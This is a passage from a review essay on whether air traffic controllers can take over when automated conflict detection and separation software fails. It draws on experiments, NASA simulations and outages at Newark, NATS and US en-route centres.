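If some states of mind, most obviously excessive trust, make people worse at noticing failures, a control centre could watch for them. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, asked participants to rate their trust, fatigue and workload at intervals while they supervised automation that resolved conflicts. When participants' trust rose above their own average, they were slower to step in at the next failure, but only if their trust was average or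 high compared with the rest of the group. For high-trust participants, each extra point on the trust scale added nearly 10 seconds to their response time.

The 2025 experiment repeated the test with the same automation and the same number of people, 102, and the effect did not appear. Across both kinds of automation, students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each additional point of trust on a ten-point scale. This association came from the students who had highlighting, and trust made no measurable difference among those whose automation resolved conflicts.

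Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen because people better understood what the highlighting would and wouldn't pick up. This is plausible, since learning a tool's limits can make someone trust it more. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and two similar experiments had conflicting findings, so a trust rating isn't a dependable warning that someone will miss a failure.

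The 2025 study found an effect of workload, although the earlier experiment had not. Each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, and each one-point rise in fatigue made them 1.40 times less likely. The students did worst when they were busy or tired, and the autothrottle accidents that Strauch reviewed fit this pattern. People often blame poor monitoring on boredom instead, partly because of Bainbridge's argument about vigilance.

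The students were also inconsistent. About 63% of the variation in whether they resolved a conflict the automation missed, and 85% of the variation in how long they took, was within the same student from one failure to the next. Some of this must come from differences between the conflicts. But someone who catches one failure may well be slow on the next or miss it, so choosing the best people can solve only part of the problem.

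In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) first tested how well people could judge by eye whether two aircraft would reach a crossing point too close together. The participants then supervised automation that did all or part of this work. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, although much of the difference between people remained unexplained. This adds to Bainbridge's concern about fading skills, because a controller who can no longer judge conflicts without automation may handle a takeover badly and may also fail to see that one is needed.

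### Conflicts wrongly marked as handled

A silent failure is even harder to notice when the display gives false reassurance. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, created this situation for 20 professional controllers at France's national civil aviation school and obtained usable data from 17. The sector was busy, averaging more than 15 aircraft at a time, with up to three conflicts to solve at once.

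The controllers worked through three phases of eight minutes each. In the first, they had a set of advanced tools, including a conflict solver that slightly changed the speeds of conflicting aircraft and put a clock symbol on their labels. In the second, they had only the kind of tools control centres use today. In the third, they had the advanced tools again, but with faults. The solver marked some aircraft as managed but did nothing about the conflict, and the tool that predicts conflicts further ahead displayed conflicts that made no sense.

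Performance did not differ significantly between the phases (p = 0.15), and neither did the controllers' ratings of themselves or the expert observers' ratings. However, these measures were poorly suited to detecting missed failures. Every minute, a window asked controllers whether they were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic. The performance score was the expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating, then by the time the controller took to answer the window. Controllers could therefore raise their scores by rating themselves lower or answering faster.

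Borghini and colleagues do not report how many of the unsolved conflicts the controllers noticed, or when. Their experiment relates brain activity to performance, as intended, but does not settle whether professionals catch a conflict that the automation has marked as handled. Only 16% of the controllers' worst moments came in the phase with faults, compared with 42% in each of the others. The faults may have made them more careful, but the phases always came in the same order, so practice could also explain the difference. A sample of 17 people is also too small to rule out a moderate decline.

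### Alerts and the cost of false alarms

Designers usually deal with silent failures by adding an alert to draw attention to conflicts that everything else has missed. Rein and colleagues describe the two warning systems that American en-route centres had in 2012. The short-term conflict alert made the aircraft's labels flash on the radar controller's display. The conflict probe, which predicted conflicts further ahead, appeared only on the second controller's display. A controller working alone in heavy traffic was unlikely to look at that display much.

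Controllers generally thought the probe produced too many false or unnecessary alerts. The FAA's researchers worried that giving it to radar controllers as well would distract them and reduce their situation awareness.

False alerts are hard to avoid because real conflicts are rare compared with harmless encounters. Suppose a system examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which will lose separation. If it warns about 99% of the real conflicts and 1% of the harmless pairs, it will produce about ten true alerts and 100 false ones. Roughly ten in every 11 alerts will be false. Engineers can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss more real conflicts or warn about them later.

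The same example shows why an accuracy figure for a warning system can mislead. The system is right about 99% of the pairs, but a system that never gave a warning would be right about 99.9%. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they judged whether the probe was good enough. They combined 34 comparisons from 12 experiments and estimated that an aid needs to be right about 65% of the time before people do better with it than without it. The probe exceeded 65% when they counted every harmless pair it correctly ignored, and fell well short when they did not.

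The 65% threshold is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. The threshold also describes performance on a whole task, including everything the aid got right, so an aid above it could still leave people worse at catching the aid's misses.

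Frequent false alerts may teach people to ignore true ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports that some aircraft collisions have been partly attributed to this "cry wolf" effect. The team looked for the effect in real traffic, using radar records of 497 conflict alerts at several en-route centres. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports that 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, respond late or lose separation. In many cases, the controllers had acted before the alert appeared.

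This is good evidence about alerts in today's control rooms because it comes from working controllers and real aircraft, but it doesn't carry over easily to automated separation. A controller who has been directing both aircraft often already knows about the conflict and can tell at a glance whether an alert needs attention. Someone supervising automation may first learn of the conflict from the alert, and would have to work out whether it is true before acting. A history of false alerts could then matter much more.

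A correct alert can also divert a controller's attention. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened while the conflict-detection tool was working as designed. Using eye tracking in the field, they concluded that there may be a trade-off between time spent examining the conflicts the tool presents and time spent searching for others. If so, controllers may miss conflicts even when the automation has not failed.

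Noticing a danger may not leave enough time to stop it. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter struck a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, a conflict alert was audible in the background of the tower controller's radio call 20 seconds before the impact. In that call, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but they may not have heard part of the instruction because they were pressing their own transmit button. The crew replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed.

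The controller was directing this traffic himself, so the accident was not a failed takeover from automation. The alert worked, and he was already talking to the helicopter crew about the jet. But a radio exchange took up the remaining seconds, and safety then depended on the crew seeing the right aircraft and avoiding it. Someone who first had to find out what the alert was about would have had even less time.

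### How the experiments differ from a control room

Most participants in these experiments were students or others without a controller's training. Working controllers have practised ways of scanning traffic and know which situations tend to cause trouble, so the student results probably understate how well human fallback would work when a centre first introduced automated separation. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though, because the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study still did worse with a faulty aid than with none. The advantage of expertise may also shrink with time. A controller who had supervised automation for ten years would have had little recent practice at finding conflicts, and none of these experiments tested such controllers.

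The experiments also leave out some of the help a real controller would have. In the 2025 study by Griffiths and colleagues, the first alarm sounded only after separation had been lost. A control centre would normally provide an earlier alert, and a second controller might be watching the same sector. Without these safeguards, the experiments underestimate how often the whole control room would notice a conflict. This is less of a problem if the aim is to measure what one person adds when the alerts have failed too.

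Other simplifications made the task easier. The students typically had eight aircraft in the sector, flying at constant speeds and heights along fixed routes. They had no radio calls to make and could resolve a conflict with a few clicks. In real traffic, a controller would have more pairs of aircraft to check and more interruptions. Higher workload was associated with more missed conflicts in the same experiment, so heavier traffic would probably lower the detection rate.

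Short sessions probably also overestimate how well people notice failures. All the outright misses in Thackray and Touchstone's two-hour experiment came in the last half-hour, so a study that stopped after 90 minutes would have found none. Control centres limit fatigue within a shift by giving staff breaks, but no laboratory session can reproduce months of supervising automation that has never been wrong.

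The most serious limit is probably the frequency of failures, which also makes people look better at noticing them than they would be in service. Griffiths and colleagues made the automation fail on one conflict in five, or about once every 15 minutes. Real tools are much more reliable. Rein and colleagues describe an FAA analysis that ran the conflict probe on about 17,000 encounters, created by shifting the times of recorded flights around Washington. The probe completely missed so few conflicts that the analysts had to count late warnings as misses. People who see a failure every 15 minutes have good reason to keep checking, but a controller might work for years without seeing one.

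The single failure in Bowden's experiment comes closer to that situation, but her participants could still expect something to happen because they were in an experiment. Thackray and Touchstone thought a definite answer might require long field studies in which researchers introduced occasional errors while people did their real work or something very like it.

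## Taking over in time, at the traffic level the automation was handling

When a controller realises that the automation has failed, the aircraft keep closing on each other while the controller works out what to do. The takeover succeeds only if the controller can separate them in the time left. Automation can increase the time a controller needs, and it can also reduce the time available if it puts more aircraft in the same airspace.

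### The time budget

For two aircraft at the same height on course to collide, the time left before they lose separation is:

Time available = (current distance − 5 nautical miles) ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so when they are 35 miles apart, they have two minutes before they are within 5 miles of each other. If their paths cross at right angles, they close at about 10.6 miles a minute and have 2 minutes and 50 seconds from the same distance. This calculation slightly understates the time for aircraft that would narrowly miss each other.

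The other side of the budget is a sum:

Time needed = rebuilding the picture + choosing a solution + transmitting it + pilot's response + manoeuvre

The controller can turn to another conflict while a crew is still responding, but can speak to only one crew at a time.

In this invented example, an alert comes 120 seconds before three separate pairs of aircraft lose separation. The controller needs 20 seconds to regain a mental picture of the traffic, then 20 seconds per conflict to choose a solution and transmit it. Each pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, and a 1,000-foot climb at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds.

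| Conflict | Controller finishes transmitting | Climb begins | Climb ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 seconds | 55 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Second | 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Third | 80 seconds | 95 seconds | 135 seconds |

The third climb ends 15 seconds too late. If the two aircraft were flying head-on at 450 knots each, they would be little more than a mile apart by then, and their safety would probably have depended on TCAS.

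In this example, regaining the picture, the pilot's response and the climb take 75 seconds in total, regardless of the number of conflicts. The controller needs at least 95 seconds' warning to solve one conflict. The next table shows how many simultaneous conflicts the controller can solve with different amounts of warning, and how many if each conflict takes twice as long to deal with.

| Warning | Conflicts solved at 20 seconds each | Conflicts solved at 40 seconds each |
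|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| 180 seconds | 5 | 2 |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 5 |

Real conflicts seldom all need to be resolved at the same moment, and a second controller might help. On the other hand, the example assumes that every crew hears the instruction correctly and that the level 1,000 feet above is free.

### How long controllers take

In May 2015, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center timed eight retired en-route controllers in a simulated sector that held up to 18 or 22 aircraft. In some runs, the controllers looked for conflicts themselves. In others, which resemble the standby role, the display hid all the traffic until software detected a conflict, then showed every aircraft and highlighted the conflicting pair.

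*How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, compares response times in the hour-long runs. Controllers who started from a hidden display took 43 to 47 seconds on average, depending on traffic, to issue a clearance after the software detected a conflict. Those who found conflicts themselves took 66 to 70 seconds after marking one. The difference was not statistically significant, and an earlier analysis that included shorter runs had found a difference in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that relieving controllers of detection makes them slower or faster.

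The researchers suggest, though, that controllers with the hidden display may have chosen simpler, cruder manoeuvres, such as altitude changes. This was partly an unintended effect of the display's design, which hid the traffic again as soon as a conflict was resolved, so a controller who had turned an aircraft off its route couldn't see when to turn it back. With the hidden display, controllers answered questions about the traffic roughly as accurately as when they had watched it throughout, but took about a second longer.

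The average with the hidden display is close to the 40 seconds that the worked example allows before the first clearance is complete. Adding 55 seconds for the pilot and the climb gives about 100 seconds. But only about half the clearances came within 30 seconds, so the slower half must have averaged about a minute or more. Clearances that slow would leave a controller with 120 seconds' warning almost no margin on a single conflict.

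Controllers might respond faster in an emergency, because a controller with several minutes to act has no reason to hurry. But the traffic in this experiment was at most 20% above today's level, and the controllers were not recovering from a failure.

### How automation can squeeze the budget from both sides

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a sequel to *Flight to the Future*, analyzes recovery by comparing the time a team of controllers needs with the time it has. The panel expected automation to raise airspace capacity. If that brings aircraft closer together, controllers have less time to respond and fewer safe solutions to choose from. In the extreme case, no solution exists.

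The panel also expected recovery to take longer as automation increased, because controllers would be less aware of the traffic and have weaker manual skills. Its graph shows the time needed to recover rising with the level of automation while the time available falls, and safety depends on the margin between the two.

In the worked example, suppose denser traffic cuts the warning from 120 seconds to 100, and a controller who has been supervising automation needs 40 seconds instead of 20 to understand the traffic situation again. The first conflict now takes 115 seconds to solve, so the controller can't solve any conflicts in time, compared with two before.

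The panel called its curve for the time needed plausible but hypothetical, and gave several reasons why the time pressure might be less severe. Automation can raise capacity by spreading out bunches of aircraft, without increasing density. Better displays and a lower workload can improve awareness. Nobody knew how fast controllers' skills would fade. Recovery also depends on conditions at the time, since losing radar at 3 a.m. is much less serious than in a peak period.

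The panel warned that planning for the median response time could lead to very different conclusions from planning for the longest. A planner who used the Ames median of about 30 seconds would find a comfortable margin, but a human fallback also has to work when the controller is slow.

### NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept

The most developed plan for automated separation assurance is the Advanced Airspace Concept, which Heinz Erzberger designed at Ames. It relies on two layers of software and a data link that sends instructions directly to aircraft.

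The strategic layer, called the Autoresolver, handles conflicts that are at least a few minutes away. It selects an aircraft to move and a type of manoeuvre, then works out a full route that returns the aircraft to its original path. It checks that the aircraft can fly the route and that the change won't create another conflict. If either check fails, it tries the next option.

The tactical layer, TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), deals with conflicts less than three minutes away, which the strategic layer has missed or failed to solve. There is no time to negotiate a complete route, so TSAFE calculates a new heading for one or both aircraft. The turn is meant to keep them clear of other traffic for a few minutes while the Autoresolver or a controller finds a way back to their routes.

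Controllers supervise the automation and handle exceptions. In one version, the software passed a conflict to the controller if its best solution involved a delay of at least 90 seconds, a turn of at least 60 degrees, or a large change in altitude or speed. Controllers also handle aircraft without a data link.

Prevot, Mercer and colleagues write in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* that the automation is also the safety net "in dire situations". The concept therefore doesn't depend on a person to solve a conflict two minutes away, which is sensible given how little time there is. But if both software layers fail, controllers are still the only people on the ground who can separate the aircraft.

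Such a joint failure is possible because the layers were less independent in practice than in the concept. Homola, Martin and colleagues report in *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment* that the tactical instructions in one simulation depended heavily on the strategic layer's conflict-detection software. When that software found a conflict late, TSAFE had to start late too.

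### People and software at two and three times the traffic

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compared three ways of resolving conflicts. In manual mode, participants designed solutions themselves, using a tool that tested proposed routes. In interactive mode, they could also request a solution from the Autoresolver and accept, change or reject it. In automatic mode, the Autoresolver worked alone, without TSAFE.

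Each participant controlled two neighbouring sectors for 30 minutes, with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft present at a time. Conflicts rose much faster than traffic, because doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Homola planned for 8 conflicts at current traffic, 32 at double and 72 at triple, although one triple-traffic scenario had 61.

The table gives the average number of times aircraft lost separation in a run.

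| Traffic | Manual | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

At triple traffic, participants working manually lost separation almost once a minute. They rated their peak workload at 6.94 out of 7, and a retired controller gave up during both of his manual runs at that traffic level. The table leaves out his results, so the true performance was probably worse than the table shows.

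The rate of conflicts helps explain the collapse. Seventy-two conflicts in 30 minutes is one every 25 seconds. If a controller handled them one at a time and needed 45 seconds for each, as in the later timing experiment, the queue would keep growing. At double traffic, a conflict arrived about every 56 seconds, which would have left about 11 seconds to spare after each one.

These results probably overstate how well a person would take over from failed automation. Even in manual mode, software detected conflicts perfectly and showed them up to 12 minutes ahead. Participants had no other duties and sent instructions by data link, so they didn't have to share a radio frequency. They controlled the traffic from the start of each run and never had to recover from a sudden failure. However, they may have done worse than working controllers would, because only four of the nine were former controllers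 and most of the others were pilots.

In the interactive runs at current traffic, participants used the Autoresolver for 73% of their solutions and changed 9% of its suggestions. At triple traffic, they used it for 96% and changed only 3%, although they rated the suggestions as less acceptable than at current traffic. They probably no longer had time to improve on them. Requiring a person to approve every action may therefore provide the least scrutiny when traffic is heaviest.

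### What the automation left for people to solve

In a 2008 Ames simulation at double and triple traffic, controllers faced scripted conflicts at short notice, sometimes with TSAFE's help and sometimes without. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) reports that 25% of these conflicts went unresolved, while the strategic software failed to resolve only 2% of its own. The difference shows how much harder conflicts are to solve at short notice, but the 25% figure combines runs with and without TSAFE, so it doesn't measure how people perform alone.

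In 2010, the researchers gave detection, strategic resolution and tactical resolution to the software and had current FAA managers and retired controllers handle the exceptions. In the 30-minute runs, the number of operational errors, the more serious class of separation loss, rose from 2 at one and a half times current traffic to 12 at double. Participants rated the operation as safe 91% of the time at the lower level and 68% at the higher one. They worried less about the number of aircraft than about how many conflicts occurred at once and how hard it was to find a clear path.

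The same project included four three-hour runs, in which one sector reached 62 aircraft, against a normal limit of 18. Prevot and colleagues designed the traffic so that aircraft would lose separation 1,450 times if nobody intervened. The software and the controllers together prevented about 97% of these losses, all but 42.

For human fallback, the timing of those 42 matters more than their number. Homola and colleagues found that the software had either detected them with three minutes or less to go or missed them altogether. When automation solves nearly everything it detects early, the conflicts it leaves for people are mostly those with the least warning. A controller's average success rate across all conflicts would therefore overstate how well they could handle the automation's failures.

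In 69% of the losses, at least one of the aircraft was climbing or descending. The paths of such aircraft are harder to predict, which explains much of the late detection. Prevot and colleagues found no sign that losses were more likely when a sector held more aircraft. But software was mostly managing that traffic, and a person taking over would also have to handle the number of aircraft.

The controllers were also busy with other work. They sent 69% of all the instructions in the three-hour runs, mostly to keep aircraft on schedule, steer them around storms or return them to their routes. Only 8% of the controllers' instructions were purely to avoid conflicts. A controller called to an urgent conflict might have to stop one of these other jobs before starting to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic.

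Intervening while the software was still active also caused problems. In 12% of the losses, the controller and the automation issued solutions that clashed. One participant in the 2010 study said the two seemed to fight each other at times. The time budget doesn't include the time a controller may need to stop the automation or find out what it has just told the aircraft to do.

Participants said that without the software it would have been "almost impossible" to tell whether a conflict was imminent. Most thought a controller who intervened should be responsible for the result, but one called responsibility a "VERY grey area" if the computer left only a minute or two to act.

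### The staged study

In August 2012, Ames simulated a gradual move from current practice to nearly full automation. Five FAA managers worked as radar controllers in neighbouring sectors around Cleveland, with six 40-minute runs at each stage.

| Stage | Aircraft limit per sector | Aircraft with data link | How conflicts were resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | None | By the controller |
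| Minimum | 22 | 25% | By the controller, with a tool for testing route changes |
| Moderate | 27 | 50% | By the controller, who could ask the software for solutions |
| Maximum | 36 | All | By the software, with the controller handling exceptions |

Mercer, Homola and colleagues report in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments* that the Maximum stage did best overall. It had twice the traffic of the Baseline stage but as few losses of separation, and controllers reported their lowest workload and greatest awareness. There were still 25 losses across the four stages, 15 of them in the Moderate stage, which had far fewer aircraft than the Maximum.

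In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues looked for reasons. The Moderate stage mixed aircraft that could receive data-link instructions with aircraft that needed spoken ones. It was also the first stage in which controllers were asked to treat the software as a partner in decisions. Controllers readily used the tools that gave them information but were reluctant to use those that proposed solutions. Mercer and colleagues add that the controllers' own solutions may have created further conflicts.

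The stages always came in the same order, so practice may have helped the controllers in the last one. The comparison is also imprecise because there were only 25 losses in total. Even so, the results favour full automation over an awkward form of partial automation, at least while the automation works.

The poor result in the Moderate stage also suggests what a partial failure might be like. If the software at the Maximum stage could still propose solutions but could no longer send them by itself, controllers would be doing roughly the job they had in the Moderate stage, where they lost separation most often, but with up to 36 aircraft in a sector instead of 27. They would also have no time to adjust. The simulation didn't include such a failure, but this inference follows closely from how the stages differed.

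### Why people may be unable to take the traffic back

Prevot and colleagues state that the primary purpose of automating separation is to let controllers manage much denser traffic than today. They explain that current sector limits exist because a person can keep track of only so many aircraft. If a centre uses automation to go beyond those limits, its controllers can't fully replace the automation when it fails, because they can still keep track of only so many aircraft.

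Training can't easily remove this problem, because even a controller whose skills have not faded at all still has a limit of 18 aircraft. Homola's manual runs also suggest this, since the participants worked manually from the start and still could not handle triple traffic.

The equipment also changes in ways that make it harder to return to manual control. At two or three times current traffic, the usual aircraft labels would cover the display, so the designers reduced most of them to little more than an altitude. Crews no longer called the controller when they entered a sector. If the data link failed too, the controller would have to open labels to find call signs and speak to each crew in turn. At ten seconds a message, giving one instruction to each of 60 aircraft would take ten minutes, even without any replies or mistakes.

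The problem is much smaller if automation doesn't increase the traffic. A centre could keep its present traffic limits and use the software to reduce workload or catch errors. Its controllers would still have to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic, and might be out of practice, but they would take over no more aircraft than people can manage. But the centre would give up the extra capacity, which is the concept's main attraction.

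### Whether conflict-free paths would buy enough time

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that controllers wouldn't take over 60 aircraft that all needed instructions at once, because the software would already have put most of them on paths that stay clear of each other for several minutes. Controllers could use that time to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic while aircraft left the sector and managers kept others out. Homola's results partly support this. At triple traffic, the runs with the Autoresolver had far fewer pairs of aircraft within 10 miles of each other than the manual runs, so controllers would have had more room to recover from a failure.

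For this to work, the clear period has to last until the traffic falls to a level people can handle. Suppose a sector holds 36 aircraft, the limit in the Maximum stage, spread evenly along routes that take 20 minutes to cross it. If no more aircraft enter, half will have left after ten minutes, which brings the number down to today's limit of 18. Getting from 62 aircraft down to 18 would take about 14 minutes.

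NASA's software did not guarantee that much time. It could detect some conflicts further ahead, but it generally waited until they were eight to ten minutes away before resolving them, because many of the more distant ones would have turned out to be false. When the software failed, two aircraft could therefore be on course to lose separation in about ten minutes, with the conflict still unresolved. Resolving conflicts earlier would lengthen the conflict-free period after a failure, but would also cause many unnecessary manoeuvres.

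The aircraft also have to fly as the software predicted, which is least certain when they are climbing or descending. Storms add uncertainty, because crews will want to leave a conflict-free path that leads into a storm. Even with rerouting, aircraft in the three-hour run with heavy traffic and growing storms spent about half as many minutes in bad weather as they would have without it. Aircraft that TSAFE has just turned are another exception, because their new headings are meant to be safe for only a few minutes.

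The reply also depends on the kind of failure. If the software signals that it has stopped, the paths it had already calculated may still be good. If it has silently missed a conflict or used bad position data, some of the paths were never clear, and the controller has no way of knowing which. The reply therefore works best for signalled failures that leave surveillance data and communication with aircraft intact.

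Finally, aircraft leaving an overloaded sector need somewhere to go. If only one sector has failed, its neighbours may be able to accept its aircraft and stop sending more. If the whole centre has lost its automation, an aircraft leaving one overloaded sector enters another. The centre then has to wait for traffic to leave its airspace, which takes longer than crossing a single sector. None of the Ames simulations from 2010 and 2012 tested this by switching off the software mid-run and leaving controllers with the traffic.

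## What control centres do when systems fail in service

Control centres sometimes lose equipment while aircraft are in the air. The controllers in these outages already had a mental picture of the traffic, but their skill often mattered less than which equipment still worked and whether their organisation could stop more aircraft from arriving.

### Newark, 28 April 2025

Approach controllers guide aircraft between the en-route airspace and an airport. They work from radar screens, so they don't have to be near the runway. In July 2024, the FAA moved responsibility for Newark's approaches from Long Island to Philadelphia because the Long Island facility was chronically short of staff. The computers that processed the radar data stayed in New York, and telecommunications lines carried the results to Philadelphia (FAA, 2025).

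On 28 April 2025, Newark's main data line failed. A backup line should have taken over but "did not kick in like it was designed to do", an FAA official told a Senate panel, according to Bloomberg's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025) reports that controllers could neither see the aircraft nor speak to the crews for 90 seconds. News 12's *Newark Liberty Int'l Airport delays prompt federal audit after FAA facility move* attributes the failure to a burnt copper wire.

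During the 90-second outage, an aircraft flying at 250 knots would have covered about 6 nautical miles, roughly twice the usual minimum separation near an airport. Without a radio, controllers couldn't have turned any aircraft, even if they had remembered every position perfectly. A person familiar with the facility told Fortune that there were no fail-safes for such a loss and that controllers had to wait for the system to come back. The crews still had their last clearances, TCAS and, in clear weather, the view from the window, and no aircraft collided.

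After the FAA restored the equipment, it was short of controllers. Some of those who handled Newark traffic took time off to recover from the stress of repeated outages, and the FAA said it couldn't quickly replace such specialised staff. The area had 22 fully certified controllers, with another 21 controllers and supervisors in training. The agency slowed arrivals and departures to match the available staff. An outage can therefore reduce the number of controllers available to handle the next one.

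The second failure came at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May and also lasted about 90 seconds. This time, at least one controller could still speak to a crew. Muntean, in *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes*, quotes the controller telling a FedEx flight that "our scopes just went black again" while handing it off. After a third failure on 11 May, the FAA said it had briefly slowed traffic while it checked that the backups were working. Sherrill (2025), then a member of Congress from New Jersey, wrote to the agency that radar and communications had gone down again and that it had ordered a 45-minute ground stop.

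On 20 May, the FAA capped Newark at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and at 34 of each at other times until late October. United Airlines had already cut 35 daily round trips. The FAA cited construction, staffing and equipment as reasons for the cap, so the outages account for only part of the lost flights.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later examined whether the move to Philadelphia had contributed to the outages of 2025. The audit drew no clear link, according to Brodsky (2026), in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*, but it found that telecommunications outages at Philadelphia had risen 28% since the move. Staffing was nearly 50% below target, so the FAA was still limiting flights at Newark. Of the 12 controllers transferred from Long Island, six had retired or left Philadelphia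 by October 2025.

In May 2025, the FAA said it was adding three data connections and a temporary backup system for Philadelphia. But on 21 September 2026, the facility lost its main and backup lines together, this time for hours. A switch on the main line failed, and staff did not discover that railway construction workers had cut the backup cable until they tried to use it. *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights* (Funk, 2026) reports that controllers had no radar or communications and that commercial traffic at Newark nearly stopped.

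### The UK flight-planning failure, 28 August 2023

The British failure was in the automatic system that processes flight plans, not in radar or radio. A flight plan gives an aircraft's intended route, height and timing, and control centres process it in advance so that controllers in each sector know what is coming. NATS, the company that runs en-route control in the UK, had used the system since 2018. The Independent reported that the system had processed more than 15 million plans before it received one it couldn't handle, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly.

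The route data included two points with the same three-letter name in different parts of the world. According to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage*, the software could not identify the UK portion of the flight. It stopped automatic processing and went into maintenance mode. The backup came online, tried to process the same plan and shut down in the same way. Both were out of action within 20 seconds.

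The backup would have helped if the main computer had broken down, but it could not protect against a flight plan that made the software fail on both. The next section covers how much such shared causes reduce the value of an extra layer. The shutdown did at least let staff know that the software had failed, because it stopped instead of passing doubtful data to controllers. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail in this obvious way.

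The human fallback was to enter flight plans by hand. According to figures from the official inquiry reported by Aviation News, the system processed 700 to 800 plans an hour in a typical busy period and about 900 at peak, while staff could enter 60. At that rate, the 800 plans from a single busy hour would have taken more than 13 hours to enter. Staff had seven terminals for the job, so with all seven in use, each produced about one plan every seven minutes. They had not been trained to enter full plans.

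Strictly, this was a 92.5% cut in the processing of flight plans, though The Independent described it as a cut in the capacity of UK airspace. Controllers could still separate aircraft, but this was of little use to flights whose plans were waiting in a queue. When people replace a machine, the slowest step they have to do by hand limits the whole operation.

The repair also depended on a person. The engineer on duty was at home for the public holiday and had to travel to the site, which took an hour and a half, because nobody could do a full restart remotely. According to the review, quoted in The Stack, the engineer's password then "could not be readily verified due to the architecture of the system". NATS solved the problem about seven hours after it began at 8:32 a.m. No aircraft was in danger, but 1,600 flights were cancelled and more than 700,000 passengers suffered delays or cancellations.

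A panel appointed by the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), produced the inquiry's final report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure*. The report made 34 recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*, which highlights earlier supplier involvement and a review of technical documentation as ways to speed up recovery. Both would help engineers, who played as large a part in this fallback as controllers did.

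### Holding departures across the United States

The American ground stop of 13 November 2026 followed a partial loss of radar and radio at 17 of the 22 en-route centres. According to the FAA's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas flooded the agency's telecommunications network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, so controllers could still track and talk to aircraft. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, stabilised it by blocking both sites.

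About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Holding departures kept others from joining them, so controllers had fewer aircraft to handle after each landing. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA noted that the stop didn't directly cause all of the cancellations.

At first, the FAA attributed the instability to its ageing network rather than its modernisation work. On 1 December, its administrator told a House subcommittee that the "bad installation" of a router was responsible (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The contractor had been trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had warned in September that moving too fast with the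 upgrades could cause such a disruption (Associated Press, *Scrutiny of FAA intensifies after communications meltdown leads to nationwide grounding*, 2026).

Work on the equipment also set off earlier outages. In January 1999, a routine test at two in the afternoon interrupted the power at the Seattle en-route centre for less than a second and disabled its radar displays and main radio system. In June 2000, new settings meant to improve the printing of flight strips triggered a hidden software error two days after they were installed, and the UK's flight-data system failed for several hours. Organisations can at least schedule such work for a quiet hour with extra staff on hand.

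### What staff told EUROCONTROL

Both of these older cases come from *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. Shorrock and Straeter combined published research with 31 interviews at four European centres, and set one interview aside. Fourteen interviewees were engineers or other technical staff. The study treats technical staff as equal partners with controllers in a recovery, because controllers deal with the effects on traffic while engineers find and repair the fault.

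Three of the outages in the study show what people fell back on.

| Outage | What failed | How long it lasted | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 1999 | Radar displays and main radio system, after a power interruption | Over half an hour for radio, 45 to 75 minutes for radar | A hard-wired emergency radio and paper strips |
| Sydney, 2000 | Main and backup power, at a busy time | About 2 minutes, then 10 more to restart the computers | Radio calls between pilots, and holding patterns fixed in advance |
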